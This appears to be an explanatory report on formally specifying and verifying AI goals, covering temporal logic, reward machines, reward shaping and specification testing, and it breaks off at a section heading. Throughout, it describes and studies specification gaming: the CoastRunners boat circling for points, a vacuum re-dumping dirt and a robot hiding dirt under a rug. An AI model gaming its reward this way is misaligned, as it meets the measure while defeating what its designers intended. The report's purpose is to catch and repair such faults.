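# Formal specification and verification of AI goals and interfaces: which faults they catch and which they miss

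## What is checked against what, and the kinds of fault

Formal methods are a branch of computer science in which engineers state mathematically what a system must do, then check by proof or exhaustive search whether it does. Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare laid the foundations in the late 1960s by showing how to attach logical assertions to a program and reason from one to the next. Chip makers now use these methods routinely, as do some builders of compilers and operating systems. In the last decade or so, researchers have tried to apply them to artificial intelligence, where much of a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote.

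A formal specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Verification means showing that the system, or a mathematical model of it, meets the specification in every case the specification covers.

### From what people want to what happens

Suppose a hospital wants a robot cart to carry medicine along its corridors without hurting anybody. An engineer turns part of that wish into a formal specification, such as "whenever the range sensor reads less than 1.5 metres, the commanded speed is zero". Someone then needs a formal model, which is the mathematical description they will prove things about. This model might treat the cart as a point with a position and a speed, on a floor with a given friction. The cart itself runs on code, probably including a neural network that picks the route if the cart is modern. The chain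 ends with the processor, the motors and the corridor, including its wet patches and visitors. Software engineers have long drawn similar chains. *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter et al., 2000) separates the world, the requirements, the specification, the program and the machine in much the same way.

A proof can relate only formal objects. The specification and the model are both formal objects. Program text becomes one once somebody has defined the exact meaning of the programming language, and a trained network with frozen weights is one because it is a (very long) formula. What the hospital wants and the corridor itself are not formal objects, so no proof can show that the specification captures what the hospital wants or that the model matches the corridor. People have to check those two steps by review, experiment and measurement.

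The gap between a model and the real system depends on what is being built. In *Turing Lecture*, written with Emerson and Clarke, Sifakis calls for faithful models, meaning that whatever holds of the model also holds of the real system. For chips, engineers can derive such a model fairly directly from the design. For software in C or Java, someone first has to define what the language means. For hardware and software together, Sifakis wrote in 2009, nobody knew how to build a faithful model as detailed as the ones for either alone.

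### Verification and validation

NASA's *IV&V Overview*, a page on the agency's independent checking of software, gives the usual pair of questions. Verification answers "Are we building the product right?" and validation answers "Are we building the right product?" In the terms used here, validation is finding out whether the specification is what people wanted. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", which is just data they hold back from training. It has little to do with this.)

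*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a verification theorem about an AI agent as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The theorem can be true and the agent can still fail to do what was wanted, because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. The paper's example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt from its container and cleans it up again. Any theorem about the quantity of dirt collected would still hold, but the requirement should have been about the state of the floor.

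The engineer cannot also verify the specification because, as Russell and colleagues point out, nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. If the hospital had one, the engineer would have used it as the specification. An engineer can compare two formal specifications with each other, which catches mistakes, but not those that both share.

### One line of code, tested and proved

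Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. The textbook line for finding the middle of the positions low and high is mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down. Its natural contract has a precondition that the caller must meet, 0 ≤ low ≤ high, and a postcondition that the result must meet, low ≤ mid ≤ high.

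A tester who tries low = 0 and high = 10 gets 5, and a few thousand random lists will also pass. Testing every case is impractical, because ordinary 32-bit integers allow about 2^61 pairs that meet the precondition, and a machine that ran a billion of them a second would need some 73 years. A proof covers every such pair of whole numbers, however large. If low ≤ high, then 2·low ≤ low + high ≤ 2·high, and the postcondition follows from halving each term.

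But the line is wrong for signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2^31 − 1. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (De Moura and Bjørner, 2011) gives the case low = high = 2^30. The sum is 2^31, which wraps around to −2^31, so the computed midpoint is negative. A solver that reasons about 32-bit arithmetic rather than unbounded integers finds this case automatically. Writing mid = low + (high − low) / 2 fixes the error because no intermediate value exceeds high, and the proof then holds for 32-bit numbers as well.

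This problem occurs in practice. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) describes his shock at learning that a binary search was broken, even though Jon Bentley had proved it correct in a well-known programming book and then tested it. A proof gives more assurance than any number of tests, but only for the cases it covers. Bentley's proof assumed whole numbers of any size, while the program ran on a machine whose fixed-size integers can overflow.

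### The tools in outline

Most programmers already use type checking. The compiler assigns every value a kind (a number, a text, a list of dates) and rejects a program that mixes them up. This takes almost no effort and in most languages establishes only shallow facts, though some type systems can distinguish metres from feet.

Model checking searches every state that a formal model can reach to determine whether the model meets its specification, usually a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. If the specification fails, the tool prints a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in the violation. Emerson and colleagues explain that n parallel processes with m states each can have m^n states between them, and that this state explosion was still the field's main obstacle in 2009, although compact encodings had made it feasible to check some systems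 with more than 10^120 states.

An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To verify a property, an engineer gives the solver the program and the *negation* of the property. If no values satisfy both, the property always holds. Otherwise, any values that do are a counterexample. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* how the same method works on neural networks, since a network is also a set of constraints between inputs and outputs.

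Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) let a person build proofs that automatic search would not find, and a small kernel inside the tool checks every step. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that a program that generates tests found 79 bugs in the C compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Verifying CompCert took a lot of work. Only 13% of its original 35,000 or so lines do any compiling, and the rest are specifications and proofs.

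In runtime monitoring, a small program compares each reading or command with the specification while the system runs. If it finds a violation, it stops the system or switches to a simpler controller. This proves nothing about future runs, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how the monitored component works internally, which is a major advantage when that component is a neural network.

### What counts as a goal, and as an interface

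In AI, people use "goal" for at least four things: the makers' intention, the written specification, the reward function, and what the trained system actually pursues. The reward function is the rule that gives a numerical score to what a learning system does, and the system is trained to increase that score.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, have a similar division and illustrate it with a robot that moves a mug. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer really wants: the mug in its new place, soon, with nothing broken. The "design specification" is the proxy the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The "revealed specification" is what the robot turns out to do. (They use "specification" more loosely than this report does.)

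The written specification and the reward function are also worth keeping apart, since one can forbid what the other encourages. Suppose the specification is "deliver the mug and never touch another object", and a programmer turns this into a reward of 10 for delivery, minus 1 for each second and minus 3 for each collision. A careful route of ten seconds earns 0, while a shortcut of six seconds that knocks over a vase earns 1, so training favours the shortcut even though it violates the specification.

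The goal that the trained system pursues is harder to determine. Behaviour is evidence of it, but two systems can act alike in every test and differently afterwards. Verification mostly avoids the question by treating the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, as a function from inputs to outputs. The proof doesn't depend on whether there is a "real" goal behind that function.

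An interface is any place where a value or command crosses from one part to another. Sensors and actuators are interfaces between the system and the world, and messages are interfaces between components, such as the cart's range finder and its brake controller. Tool calls are the newest kind. A language model writes a function's name and arguments, and an ordinary program runs the function, which may send an e-mail or delete a file. Dolcetti and colleagues single out the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, because it joins very different components and opens new points of attack between them. They also complain that most work verifies models and not the systems around them, which seems a fair criticism.

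### Six kinds of fault

The hospital cart can go wrong in six ways that matter here. All the examples are invented.

| Fault | What it is | Place on the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The formal statement differs from what people wanted | Between intention and specification | The rule covers obstacles ahead, so the cart reverses into a nurse |
| Unit mismatch | Two components read the same number in different units, scales or frames of reference | At an interface between components | The sensor sends 80 for 80 centimetres and the brake controller reads 80 metres |
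| Implementation bug | The code departs from a correct specification | Between specification and code | A programmer types "greater than" for "less than", and the cart brakes only when the way is clear |
| Learned-behaviour fault | A trained system behaves otherwise than its correctly coded reward was meant to teach | Between reward function and trained policy | Everyone in training wore a uniform, so the cart stops for uniforms and not for visitors |
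| False assumption | A proof relies on something about the machine, the world or its users that does not hold | Between formal model and machine or world | The proof takes the braking distance on a dry floor, and someone has just mopped |
| Checker bug | The verification tool accepts a false claim | Beside the chain, in the tool | The tool skips one branch of the program and reports that every branch brakes |

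Verification works best on implementation bugs, which are mismatches between two formal objects. It can in principle also catch a fault in learned behaviour, provided that someone can write down the relevant property and the network is small enough for the tools. It misses a unit mismatch as long as both components handle bare numbers, because a value such as 80 is valid in either unit. Once an engineer puts the units into the types or the contract, a routine check will find the mismatch.

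Wrong specifications and false assumptions occur in the two steps that no proof covers. A checker bug is a fault in the trusted base, which is everything that nobody has proved correct but that must be correct for a proof to establish its conclusion. With any of these three faults, the checker can accept the proof and the cart can still hit someone.

The boundaries between these kinds of fault are slightly blurred. The faulty midpoint line is an implementation bug if nobody has proved anything about it, but given Bentley's proof, it is a false assumption about the machine. Specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, counts as wrong specification because the system did meet the specification as written. Rudner and Toner add that the crude cases usually come to light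 before deployment. They worry about slow, subtle cases that may show only at large scale.

### Five challenges for verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) has become the field's own account of why formal specification and verification are harder with AI. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and it checks whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. Engineers can supply all three for a device driver, but all three are in doubt for a car that brakes by itself when a camera and a neural network report an obstacle.

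One challenge is modelling a self-driving car's environment, because nobody can list in advance who will be on the road or what they will do. If the model lets other cars do anything at all, the verifier will always find an accident, because another driver can always ram the car. If the model restricts what they do, the proof holds only when real drivers stay within those restrictions.

"Recognise every pedestrian" has no formal specification, unlike "keep a safe distance", because there is no definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Faster computers won't solve this problem. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying what the whole car must do and deriving from that what the network must get right. This helps, but it doesn't settle whether the network recognises the pedestrian.

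The learning system itself is also hard to verify. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, and the network that processes it may have tens of millions of parameters. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so a proof about last week's weights may not hold for this week's.

Another challenge concerns the computational engines, the programs that generate training data, run tests and search for proofs. Part of the difficulty is theoretical, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether even a fairly simple system that mixes switching and continuous motion ever reaches a given state. The remaining challenge is to design AI systems that are correct by construction, so that engineers build in the guarantee from the start instead of looking for it in a finished network.

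Dolcetti and colleagues note that in late 2025 the benchmarks in the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers had between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models had hundreds of billions. Even the largest benchmarks were roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than those models. For now, proofs about neural networks are limited to small ones, and with a language model the realistic target for a proof is the software around it.

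## Writing the goal as a formal specification

The hospital cart's rule about stopping for obstacles concerns a single moment, but most goals also involve the order of events. For example, the cart should collect the medicine before it goes to the ward, reach the ward at some point, and never enter the operating theatre on the way. Engineers often write such goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing a run, the endless sequence of states a system passes through. To train a system on the goal, they can turn the formula into an automaton and the automaton into rewards. Errors can arise at each of these steps.

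### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the cart is at the ward". The ordinary connectives (and ∧, or ∨, not ¬, implies →) combine them, and four operators deal with time.

| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next: X p | p is true at the following step | X moving: the cart is moving one step from now |
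| Always: G p | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬theatre: the cart never enters the operating theatre |
| Eventually: F p | p is true now or at some later step | F ward: the cart reaches the ward sooner or later |
| Until: p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | ¬ward U medicine: the cart stays out of the ward until it has the medicine, which it does get |

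The operators can be nested, and their order matters. G(call → F ward) means that every call is eventually followed by a visit to the ward. G F dock means that the cart keeps returning to its charging dock. F G dock means that it eventually parks there and never leaves, so an engineer who writes F G instead of G F has specified a useless cart.

Proving a violation of "always" also takes different evidence from proving a violation of "eventually". If the cart enters the theatre, a finite recording can prove that it broke G ¬theatre, but no finite recording can prove that it broke F ward, because the cart might still reach the ward later. Proving that an "eventually" has failed requires showing that the system is stuck, for instance in a loop that it will repeat forever.

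### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton is a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them as events occur. To translate a formula into one, split each operator into what must hold now and what remains for later:

- F p = p ∨ X F p
- G p = p ∧ X G p
- p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))

In an example from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), a robot on a grid must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations on the floor. With c for coffee, o for the office and d for a decoration, one way to write this is ¬d U (c ∧ X(¬d U o)).

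Each state of the automaton records what the robot still has to do. The whole formula remains until the robot reaches the coffee, and then only ¬d U o remains. When the robot then reaches the office, the formula is satisfied. If it steps on a decoration before that, no later behaviour can satisfy the formula. The automaton therefore has four states, one for each possible remainder. The method works in general because what remains is always a combination of the formula's own parts, so the number of remainders is finite, although it can grow exponentially or worse with the length of the formula.

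A goal like G F dock never reduces to "satisfied" or "violated", because it always requires another visit to the dock. Its automaton therefore needs a rule for infinite runs. Usually, it accepts a run if the run passes through some marked state infinitely often.

### Reward machines

A learning system needs numerical rewards, and the standard framework for defining them is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, a reward function, and a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The reward is "Markov" if it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and the next state). If the states are just grid squares, a Markov reward can't be given specifically for delivering coffee, because the robot's state at the office door is the same whether or not it went to the coffee machine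 first.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine solves this by attaching rewards to the transitions of an automaton. It has a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a function δu that gives the next state for each set of detected events, and a function δr that gives the reward. For the coffee task, the transition from "has coffee" to "delivered" gives a reward of 1 and every other transition gives 0. A labelling function detects which events have just occurred in the world and passes them to the machine. If it labels tea as coffee, the robot gets the reward for delivering tea, however carefully someone checked the machine.

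Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* (2020), the longer version of the work, that the reward becomes Markov again if the learner treats the pair (square, machine state) as the state. A grid of 100 squares and a machine with four states give at most 400 such pairs, and the learner can then use any ordinary learning algorithm. Camacho and colleagues argued in *LTL and Beyond* (2019) that programs can translate a range of formal languages into reward machines, so people need not draw the machines by hand.

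The structure also speeds up learning. If the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary algorithm learns only that this earned no reward. The algorithm from 2018, called QRM, also calculates the reward for the same step in every other state of the reward machine, so it learns the way to the office before the robot has ever found the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that QRM converges to an optimal policy when it stores a separate value for every state and action. A more aggressive method, which trains one small policy for each transition, has no such guarantee. It may send the robot to the nearest coffee machine when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

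Reward machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. These include sequences, loops and conditions, but not unlimited counting. For example, no reward machine can express "Return exactly as many trays as you collected" unless someone sets a maximum number of trays. The standard solution is to use *pushdown* automata, which add an unlimited stack, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward machines in this way.

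### Checking a reward before training

A reward machine is a formal object, so a model checker can examine it before training begins. Mallozzi, Pardo Jimenez and colleagues (2018) built tools for this in *MoVEMo* and tried them on a simulated racing car. The designer draws a state machine for each aim, such as staying in the middle of the road, holding 100 km/h on the straights, avoiding damage or keeping clear of other cars. Each state has its own reward, and the system combines these rewards into a single number. The finished model had six machines with 21 states in total.

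The designer then writes requirements for the reward in a temporal logic. One of them is that whenever the car is on a straight and more than 10 km/h below its target speed, the speed reward is negative. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, tries every combination of sensor values, after rounding them to a finite grid. The designer uses any counterexample to repair the reward and runs the check again. Once everything passes, another program converts the machines into a runtime monitor that hands out the rewards during training. (That conversion is code and can have bugs of its own.)

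Over 100 trials without opponents, the car needed an average of 146 training episodes to complete 20 laps, compared with 303 under a simple reward formula from earlier work. It was in the centre of the road 84% of the time, compared with 61% under the simple formula. With other cars on the track, it again needed fewer episodes (926 against 1,313) but was stuck more often (37% of the time against 30%). These figures don't measure how much the checking contributed, because they compare the detailed reward with a simple one, and nobody trained a car on the detailed reward with its bugs left in.

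One of the printed requirements also looks faulty. It is meant to ensure that the overall reward is positive when the car is central, undamaged and close to its target speed, but its condition includes both a "speed error" below 10 and a gap between target and actual speed above 10. If those are the same quantity, no state meets the condition, so the requirement is satisfied whatever the reward is.

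A more important limitation is that both requirements that Mallozzi and colleagues print concern the reward in individual states, such as whether it is negative when the car is too slow. They don't cover what a car would do to maximise its total reward over a whole race, and a reward with the right sign in every state can still favour a terrible policy.

### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners understand that they should finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI trained a system to maximise the score, which it had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets,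 timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

An invented race shows how the arithmetic can produce this. Suppose the boat is at the mouth of a lagoon. A circuit of the lagoon takes 20 steps, earns a reward of 30 at the end and returns the boat to the mouth. Going straight to the finish takes 60 steps, earns a reward of 100 and ends the race. Rewards have a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

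- Circling forever is worth 30(γ^20 + γ^40 + γ^60 + …) = 30γ^20 / (1 − γ^20) = 30 × 0.818 / 0.182 ≈ 135.
- Finishing at once is worth 100γ^60 = 100 × 0.547 ≈ 55.

If the boat completes one circuit and then finishes, the value is about 69. Two circuits raise it to about 81 and three to about 91. The value keeps rising towards 135 as the boat completes more circuits before finishing, so the optimal policy never finishes.

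To find this out before training, the designer needs a second statement of the goal, here F finish. The race has only about 80 states, so an exact planning algorithm can compute the optimal policy. This policy fixes every choice, so a model checker can then determine whether the resulting run satisfies F finish. It doesn't, and the counterexample is the 20-step circuit of the lagoon, repeated forever. The designer can see from this exactly where the reward and the requirement conflict. A real video game is much harder to check because someone would first have to build a formal model of it that is small enough to solve.

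The obvious repair is to increase the prize for finishing. At a discount of 0.99 it has to exceed about 246. At 0.999 it has to exceed about 1,576, because the boat's future circuits then count for more. Changing the discount instead gets nowhere, since with a prize of 100 there is no discount at all that makes finishing the better choice. (Writing y for γ^20, finishing wins only if y²(1 − y) is above 0.3, and that expression never exceeds 0.15.)

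A reward machine removes the conflict more reliably by paying for the circuit only once.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no circuit paid for | Boat completes a circuit | u₁ | 30 |
| u₀ | Boat finishes | End | 100 |
| u₁: circuit already paid for | Boat completes a circuit | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | Boat finishes | End | 100 |

Every other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. Circling forever is now worth only 25, finishing at once is still worth 55, and one circuit followed by the finish is worth 69. The optimal policy therefore circles the lagoon once and then finishes, which satisfies F finish. The same holds for any discount strictly between 0 and 1, because only finishing gives a reward in u₁. A designer who does not want the detour can set the 30 to zero.

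All of this concerns the *optimal* policy. Whether training actually produces that policy, or one that pursues something else, is a separate problem.

### What reward shaping preserves

If a boat is rewarded only at the finish, it may never learn anything, because steering at random may never get it there. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which they call shaping. These additions can change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

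Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its "potential". For each move from state s to state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole run the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), as long as the potential is bounded and is zero wherever a run can end. Since this amount depends only on where the run started, every policy gains the same and their ranking doesn't change.

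Suppose the boat's potential is minus the number of steps to the finish. At a distance of 60, a step towards the finish then earns 0.99 × (−59) + 60 = 1.59, and a step away earns −0.39, so the learner gets useful guidance from its first move. In the original race, though, shaping adds exactly 60 to the value of both options, bringing circling forever to about 195 and finishing to about 115. Circling remains the optimal policy, so the boat still never finishes.

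Conversely, according to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. Suppose there is no lagoon and the designer gives a reward of 3 for every step towards the finish and nothing for a step back. A boat one step from the line earns 103 × 0.99 ≈ 102 by crossing it, but 3(γ² + γ⁴ + …) ≈ 148 by backing up and advancing again forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to additions that don't come from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

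Reward machines can supply a potential automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm treats the machine as a tiny decision problem, computes the value of each of its states, and derives the potential from those values. The robot then gets some credit for picking up the coffee, and the theorem guarantees that this credit can't make picking up coffee a goal in itself.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

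Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards in finite environments. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of finite runs. For each definition, they proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. One such task is for a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

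The proof is short enough to give for a hospital cart that alternates forever between ward A and ward B. It must ring its bell in exactly one of the two wards, and either will do. Ringing doesn't affect where the cart goes, so its total reward is a part earned in A plus a part earned in B. Writing V(ring, silent) for the value of ringing in A and staying silent in B, it follows that

V(ring, silent) + V(silent, ring) = V(ring, ring) + V(silent, silent).

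If both correct policies have the highest possible value M, the left side is 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes the two correct policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to ring in both wards or in neither.

To test how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm turns a task into a set of linear inequalities and, in polynomial time, either returns a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It needs an exact description of the environment, which is a real restriction because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and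 yet no single reward that works in both.

Adding memory often solves the problem. A reward machine that records whether the cart rang in the last ward, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the cart's next choice differs, rewards both correct policies and neither of the others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that later work by Abel and others resolves one of the counterexamples by constructing extra state. So the theorem is mainly a reason to choose the state carefully, rather than to give up on rewards. Other limits concern the form of the goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on risk as well as on the average, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the system could do as well as what it does.

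### Goals that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn

Some goals are easy to write down but impossible to learn with a guarantee. Suppose a robot must press one of two buttons at every step, and the specification is G ¬trap. One button is harmless, and the other opens a trapdoor with a tiny probability p each time. Pressing the harmless button forever satisfies the specification with certainty, while pressing the other forever satisfies it with probability zero. This is because the chance of surviving n presses is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

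If a learning algorithm tries each button 100,000 times and p is one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that the trapdoor never opens. In that case the algorithm has no evidence about which button is which, so it can only guess, with an even chance of choosing a perfect policy or a worthless one. Fixing a larger number of trials in advance doesn't help in general, because the same problem arises when p is small enough. So no algorithm can guarantee that, after a number of trials fixed in advance, it will have a nearly optimal policy for every temporal-logic goal over an infinite future. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for QRM, which concerns the limit as the number of trials goes to infinity. A designer can also avoid the problem by knowing, from a source other than the trials, that p is at least, say, one in a thousand.

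One remedy is to give the goal a deadline. If the specification is to avoid the trap for the next 1,000 steps, the wrong button fails only about 0.1% of the time, so an algorithm that can't tell the buttons apart loses very little by choosing wrongly. Discounting has a similar effect. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of ending the run after each step. The average run is then 100 steps long, and the wrong button fails about 0.01% of the time.

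Both remedies make the goal learnable by changing it. A policy that is nearly perfect over 1,000 steps may press the wrong button, and a robot that presses it once a second for a year will almost certainly fall through the trapdoor. Whether this matters depends on how long the robot will be in service, which the designer should decide rather than accept the software's default discount.

### Refining a specification automatically

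SpectRL is a specification language for reinforcement learning whose specifications apply to finite runs. It has four constructions: achieve a condition, ensure that a condition holds throughout another task, do one task and then another, or do either of two tasks. A program converts any specification in the language into a graph in which each edge is a small task, getting from one region to another while staying inside a safe area.

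Even a correct specification of this kind may give a learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which looks for edges where the trained policy keeps failing and uses sampled runs to adjust the specification. It can shrink the target or the safe area, insert a waypoint, restrict where the task starts or find a route through another region. In one test, the goal region included a walled-off room from which the robot couldn't escape. AutoSpec removed that room from the goal, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to about 60%, while the average running time rose from around 240 seconds to 390.

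Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original one. They do not guarantee that AutoSpec will find a useful refinement, and they note that no algorithm could guarantee this in general because the underlying problem is undecidable. AutoSpec also depends on the learning algorithm it is used with. When that algorithm spread its exploration over every edge at once, some edges had no successful runs to study, and AutoSpec could do nothing. Even with a 60% success rate, two in five runs fail in a simple environment of rooms and doors.

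Ambadkar and colleagues cite DeepLTL, from 2025, among the systems that handle complex temporal-logic tasks without separate training on each one. With such a system, correcting a specification would require much less retraining.

AutoSpec guarantees that a refined specification is at least as strict as the original, so if the original requires the wrong thing, the refined version does too.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

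The check in the boat race worked only because someone had written F finish separately from the reward. Such a check cannot catch a conflict with a requirement that the designer never wrote down.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a robot on a grid of 25 squares that can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. Trained on the sensor's count, the robot reached 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending the episode while still carrying dirt, and added demonstrations of honest cleaning to the training. The new robot also reached 23, never used the rug, and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt.

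Osei also proves that in this grid the gain in the sensor's count always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised acts. A hard cap on those acts would therefore guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given gain. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the grid goes from 20 clean-looking squares to 23, a gain of 3, but the check of the formula for the first robot uses a gain of 2. This is probably a reporting error, and the argument is sound. But the experiment is reported in a preprint and uses a single fixed layout, and the equation holds only because the rug and the undelivered load are the only ways to cheat in this grid. If the robot could also block the sensor, the equation would fail, and the penalty wouldn't cover the blocking.

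The repaired boat race has the same weakness. Its reward machine passes the check against F finish, but the boat in CoastRunners also rammed other boats, and neither the formula nor the machine covers collisions. If ramming a rival gets the boat to the finish line sooner, the optimal policy rams it, and the model checker reports no fault. Adding G ¬collision to the requirements would expose the problem, but someone has to think of collisions to add it.

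## Checking that the specification says what was meant

An engineer can test a specification much as a programmer tests code, though nobody can prove that it matches what people wanted. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort. Suppose several medicine carts share a hospital lift, and the requirement is "every request is eventually granted", or G(request → F grant) in temporal logic.

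### Can anything satisfy it?

The engineer should first look for contradictions. Those among the assumptions are more dangerous than those among the requirements, because they make every system pass rather than fail and so are harder to notice. Suppose someone mistypes the precondition of the binary-search midpoint as "low ≤ high and high < low". No numbers satisfy it, so a verifier will accept any postcondition, even "mid = 17". The engineer can catch this by using an SMT solver to search for values that satisfy the precondition. If none exist, every proof that relies on it is worthless.

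A harder question is whether a controller can satisfy the specification whatever the rest of the world does. Suppose the hospital adds that the lift must not move during a fire alarm, and that an alarm never stops. A run with no alarm in which the lift answers every call satisfies the specification. But no controller can guarantee this, because an alarm may start at step 1 and a cart may call at step 2. The hospital then has to decide what should happen when a cart calls during an alarm, which it had probably not thought about.

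### Passing because nothing happened

Now suppose the engineer models the lift with two variables, request and grant, both false at the start. The engineer writes a rule for when grant changes but forgets one that lets the carts press the button, so request stays false forever.

The model checker evaluates "request → F grant" at each step. An implication with a false left side is true whatever is on the right, so if no request ever occurs, the formula holds at every step and the tool reports success. It would report the same for a lift with no motor. A specification that holds only because its condition never arises is *vacuously* true.

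To expose this, the engineer can ask the model checker to prove G ¬request and hope that the proof fails. More generally, the engineer can replace each part of the formula in turn with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and check again. If the harder formula still holds, that part made no difference to the result. Replacing F grant with "false" gives G ¬request. Replacing request with "true" gives G F grant, which means that the lift keeps coming whether or not anybody calls.

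| Model of the lift | G(request → F grant) | G ¬request | G F grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cart can call, and the lift never comes | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Carts can call, and the lift comes every third step regardless | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Carts can call, and the lift comes only when called | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Carts can call, and the lift never comes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

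The original formula gives the same result for the first three models, but the engineer intended only the third. Some vacuous passes are harmless, such as a rule about fires passing in a model whose designer deliberately left fires out. A person therefore still has to read the warnings.

### Examples of good and bad behaviour

Next, the engineer writes down some runs by hand and compares what the formula does with each of them against what it should do.

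- A cart calls at step 1 and the lift comes at step 3. The formula accepts this, correctly.
- A cart calls and the lift never comes. The formula rejects this, correctly.
- Two carts on different floors call at steps 1 and 2, and the lift comes once, at step 3. The formula accepts this, although one cart is still waiting.
- A cart calls and the lift comes a year later. The formula accepts this too.

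The last two runs show that the formula is too weak. The hospital needs a separate requirement for each cart, and a deadline.

Bad examples are essential here because a specification that is too weak accepts every good example. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. One specification for it requires a non-empty array as a precondition and, as a postcondition, a result at least as large as every element. The verifier accepts it. But for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], it also allows the results 14 and 100, and for an empty array it allows any result, because the precondition excludes that case. Of four wrong outputs the paper lists, this specification rejects only one, the result 3 for the array above. Requiring the result for a non-empty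 array to be one of its elements raises the number rejected to three, and also requiring −1 for an empty array raises it to four.

Good examples catch the opposite mistake. If the charging dock is against a wall, the cart can never charge under its rule about standing still within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, even though the rule looks cautious and sensible.

### Breaking the system on purpose

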